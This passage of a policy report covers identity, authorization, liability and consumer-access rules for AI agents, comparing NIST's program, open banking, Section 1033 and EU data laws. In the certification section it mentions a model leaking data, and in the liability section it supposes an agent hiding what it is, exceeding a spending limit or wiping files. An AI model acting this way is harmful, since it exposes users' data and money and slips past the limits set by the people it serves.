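By Chan's standard, this is enough to justify governments bringing companies together to work on identity, but not yet enough to justify a compulsory interface for every service.

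### NIST's program

The US government has started to bring companies together. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST (2026) also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

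The more concrete work is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues that drew more than 600 responses. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the center proposes to connect commercially available products in its laboratory and write a practical guide based on the results. This could help with the waiting problem, because a mail service takes less risk in supporting a token that names both Ruth and her agent if it can see that the token works with several vendors' products.

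The center's work has progressed slowly compared with the development of agents. The center has released a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, and now accepts comments continuously. But on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it still asks whether a demonstration or something else would be most useful. (The center uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI" on the page.) In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration as something planned for the future.

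The project also concentrates on company systems, so it would help Ruth's employer more than Ruth. NIST recognizes that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. It mentions that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage.

The EU and Britain are closer to doing the one task Chan assigns to governments. EU countries must offer residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and banks and some other companies will later have to accept them. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets public bodies share information with registered identity-checking companies at a person's request. Both could help Ruth prove who she is, but not that she sent a particular agent.

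### Government websites as a test case

Governments also run services, and could let agents use them. *RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), had agents look for a way to obtain a birth certificate in 166 countries, stopping wherever a site required a login. The score for interfaces built for software was zero in 84% of observations. The study tested only one service. The researchers also connected from a single location in the US, so some countries may have blocked them as foreign traffic.

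A few governments have published MCP servers. The US Government Publishing Office has a preview version of one for official documents, and India's covers 21 sets of official statistics, up from an initial seven. These servers provide only public information, so they don't have to handle consent, spending limits or revocation.

A passport office that let agents file applications would have to solve those problems. It also wouldn't lose advertising revenue if people stopped visiting its website, which makes it a better first adopter than many companies. Jordan and colleagues suggest registers of certified agents that residents could authorize to act for them under a digital power of attorney. They want clear rules and automated reviews so that officials can't use certification to block agents they dislike.

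### What open banking required

Open banking is the best precedent for forcing companies to build an interface. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords, then log in and read the bank's website, much as Ruth's agent might do with the airline. In 2017, Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to pay for a common standard and build interfaces that followed it. An EU law, PSD2, required banks across Europe, including Britain, to open customers' accounts to such apps from January 2018. Detailed technical rules followed in 2019.

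The rules covered several matters that agent standards mostly leave to each company:

- **Access.** A bank has to let a licensed company read an account or start a payment if the customer agrees. It can't demand a contract with that company first.
- **Identification.** The company presents a digital certificate linked to its license. If the bank's interface fails, the company may be allowed to use the customer website instead, but it still has to identify itself.
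- **Consent.** The customer agrees to the access and signs in with the bank. The company can then normally fetch account data up to four times a day without the customer present.
- **Refusal.** A bank can refuse a company only if it has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it has to report the refusal to the regulator.
- **Liability.** If someone makes an unauthorized payment, the bank normally refunds the customer by the end of the next business day. It can then recover the money from the other company if that company was at fault. The other company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

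These rules would settle much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. On Ruth's trip, her agent would have to identify itself, and the airline couldn't refuse it just for skipping the offers for hotels and seat upgrades. If the agent bought a ticket she hadn't authorized, she would get her money back before the two companies argued about the cost.

Open banking in Britain had about one million users in January 2020, two years after it began, and more than 15 million by July 2025. EU rules didn't prescribe a single technical standard, so companies had to work with several, and the European Banking Authority had to tell banks in 2020 to remove obstacles from their interfaces. Britain had a dedicated body to write its standard and required nine banks to pay for it, so the legal right to access alone doesn't explain its results.

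The rules also needed correcting. Customers originally had to sign in to the bank again every 90 days, and companies complained that they lost users each time. The EU extended the period to 180 days, while Britain let customers reconfirm with the company they were using instead. A permanent rule about how often Ruth must approve her agent could easily cause the same problem.

Common interfaces are easier to require of banks than of most services, because banks already have licenses and regulators, and a balance or a payment means roughly the same thing at every bank. Airlines, hotels and calendars have much less in common, so a law that specified every field would probably be out of date before services finished implementing it. A law could instead require access, identification and revocation, and leave the format to a standards body.

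### The American fight over fees

The US tried to follow with a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law that gives people a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized the rule in October 2024. It would have required banks to build standard interfaces and share data for free, according to PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite*.

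A federal court has barred the CFPB from enforcing its Section 1033 open banking rule while the agency reconsiders it. The first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed with the rule formally in place but without practical effect (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026). In August, the CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review, generally one of the last steps before publication (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026).

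The main dispute is over who pays for sharing account data. JPMorgan Chase wanted companies that collect this data for apps to pay fees, citing the cost of data sharing and security. App companies said the fees could put some of them out of business. According to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*, the bank later reached deals with Plaid, the largest of these data companies, and others. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expect either the banks or the app companies to sue, depending on what the CFPB decides about fees.

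Fees per request would matter more for agents than for people. Suppose a bank allows 100 free requests a month and charges one cent for each further one. A customer who checks her balance daily would pay nothing, but an agent that checks it every hour would make 720 requests in a 30-day month and incur $6.20 in fees. At that price, the agent's provider might be tempted to go back to reading the balance from the bank's website.

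There is also a dispute about who may ask for the data. The 2010 law covers consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives", and the CFPB has reopened the question of what this phrase means, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025). Congress presumably meant people and companies with authority to act for a consumer, so the company behind an AI agent might qualify, but a program doesn't qualify just because it is called an agent. Banks wanted to limit access to companies with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the customer's interests first, but people in the industry told Bloomberg Government that the CFPB probably wouldn't require this.

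Meanwhile, American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that large US banks are building interfaces with selected partners, partly to end unsafe practices. This supports Chan's view that companies will build useful infrastructure without a mandate. But when access depends on private deals, a small agent provider may have to accept whatever price a big bank sets.

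### Do data-portability laws reach agents?

If Ruth lived in Paris, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would let her obtain much of the personal data she had given a company, in a format that software can read. She could pass it to her agent, or ask the company to send it directly to the agent provider where that is technically feasible. But the company would normally have a month to respond, so the data might not arrive in time for her agent to help with a flight next Tuesday.

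The Digital Markets Act is faster but covers only services that the European Commission has designated as important gateways. The owners of these services have to give users, and companies that users authorize, free, continuous and real-time access to the users' data. An agent could therefore get a customer's order history from Amazon's marketplace. It couldn't use this right to get her data from her airline, or from Gmail or Outlook.com, which the Commission decided in 2023 not to designate.

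The act's rules on operating systems may matter more. They require Google and Apple to give other companies access to the Android and iOS features that Google's and Apple's own services use. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI services that compete with Google's Gemini on Android phones.

Neither portability right lets an agent buy a ticket or change an appointment. Both rights can also undermine narrow permissions, since an export may give the agent far more data than its task requires. Britain's 2025 act goes further by letting ministers create schemes in which authorized companies can take actions for a customer as well as read data. But no industry has to comply until ministers make separate regulations, so the act alone doesn't give Ruth the right to have an agent deal with an airline for her.

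### What else could move companies?

| Lever | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory interface | Companies in the industries the law names | Years | Consumers and companies |
| Purchasing requirements | Suppliers that want the contract | Months, or at the next renewal | Mainly companies and public bodies |
| Tests and certification | Nobody, unless a law or customer demands them | Months, once a standard is stable | Both, if the results are public |
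| Insurance | Companies that need cover | Usually at the yearly renewal | Mainly companies, though it can pay injured consumers |
| Liability rules | Whoever the law or contract holds responsible | A few years for card networks, often longer for laws and courts | Consumers most directly |

**Purchasing requirements** are the quickest way to improve workplace systems. Ruth's employer could refuse to buy a mail service unless it records agents separately, cuts them off within five minutes and lets the company export its register. It could also ask the airline for an agent interface when negotiating business fares. That would help with Ruth's personal account only if the airline then offered the same interface to everyone.

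Governments are large enough customers to influence whole products. Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's guidance isn't binding but often shapes purchasing standards and what regulators expect. Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) reports that NIST's September guidelines on protecting tokens, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, are for federal agencies and their cloud providers. A cloud provider that changes its token system to satisfy them may well offer the same system to private customers. But a government can't demand a common way to identify agents until it has chosen one. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official admitted US agencies don't yet have a unified system for this.

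**Tests and certification** work best for behavior that a tester can observe. A tester could revoke a token and time how long the service keeps accepting it, or check whether a $600 limit blocks a $740 purchase. The OpenID Foundation already runs such tests for sign-in software, and Brazil requires banks in its open banking system to pass them.

An agent's behavior is much harder to certify. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes that agents be required to pass behavioral safety tests before they get access to sensitive systems, and that insurers use the results. But Claude Opus 5 leaked data more often in one company's agent software than in another's, so a certificate for the model alone would be misleading. A certificate would also need renewing whenever the model or its tools changed.

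**Insurance** can spread a security measure quickly when insurers know it reduces claims. After heavy losses to ransomware, many insurers began to require a second sign-in factor from companies that wanted cyber cover. They have much less experience with agents, and some may exclude AI from their policies. Standard wording for such exclusions became available to US insurers in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the company with the risk but without guidance on which controls to install. Open banking rules avoided this problem by making insurance a condition of the license.

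**Liability rules** can encourage adoption without prescribing the technology. In October 2015, US card networks changed their rules so that losses from counterfeit-card fraud in shops generally fell on whichever side, the shop or the bank that issued the card, hadn't switched to chips. The number of US shop locations accepting chip cards rose from about 400,000 at that point to more than three million three years later. The networks didn't need a new law to make this change because shops and banks had already agreed to their rules.

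The networks could do something similar for agents. If Ruth's agent presented her signed $600 limit and the airline charged $740 anyway, the airline would bear the loss. If the agent concealed what it was or ignored the limit, the agent provider would bear the loss, provided it had a contract with the networks.

Existing consumer law is less clear. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorized. Ruth authorized her agent to buy a ticket, so the airline or her bank could argue that the cap doesn't apply. The EU's new product liability law, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes its producer responsible for defects even without negligence. It covers the destruction of personal files, so it could help if an agent wiped Ruth's family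 photos, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an overpriced ticket. She would also still need a record of what the agent did.
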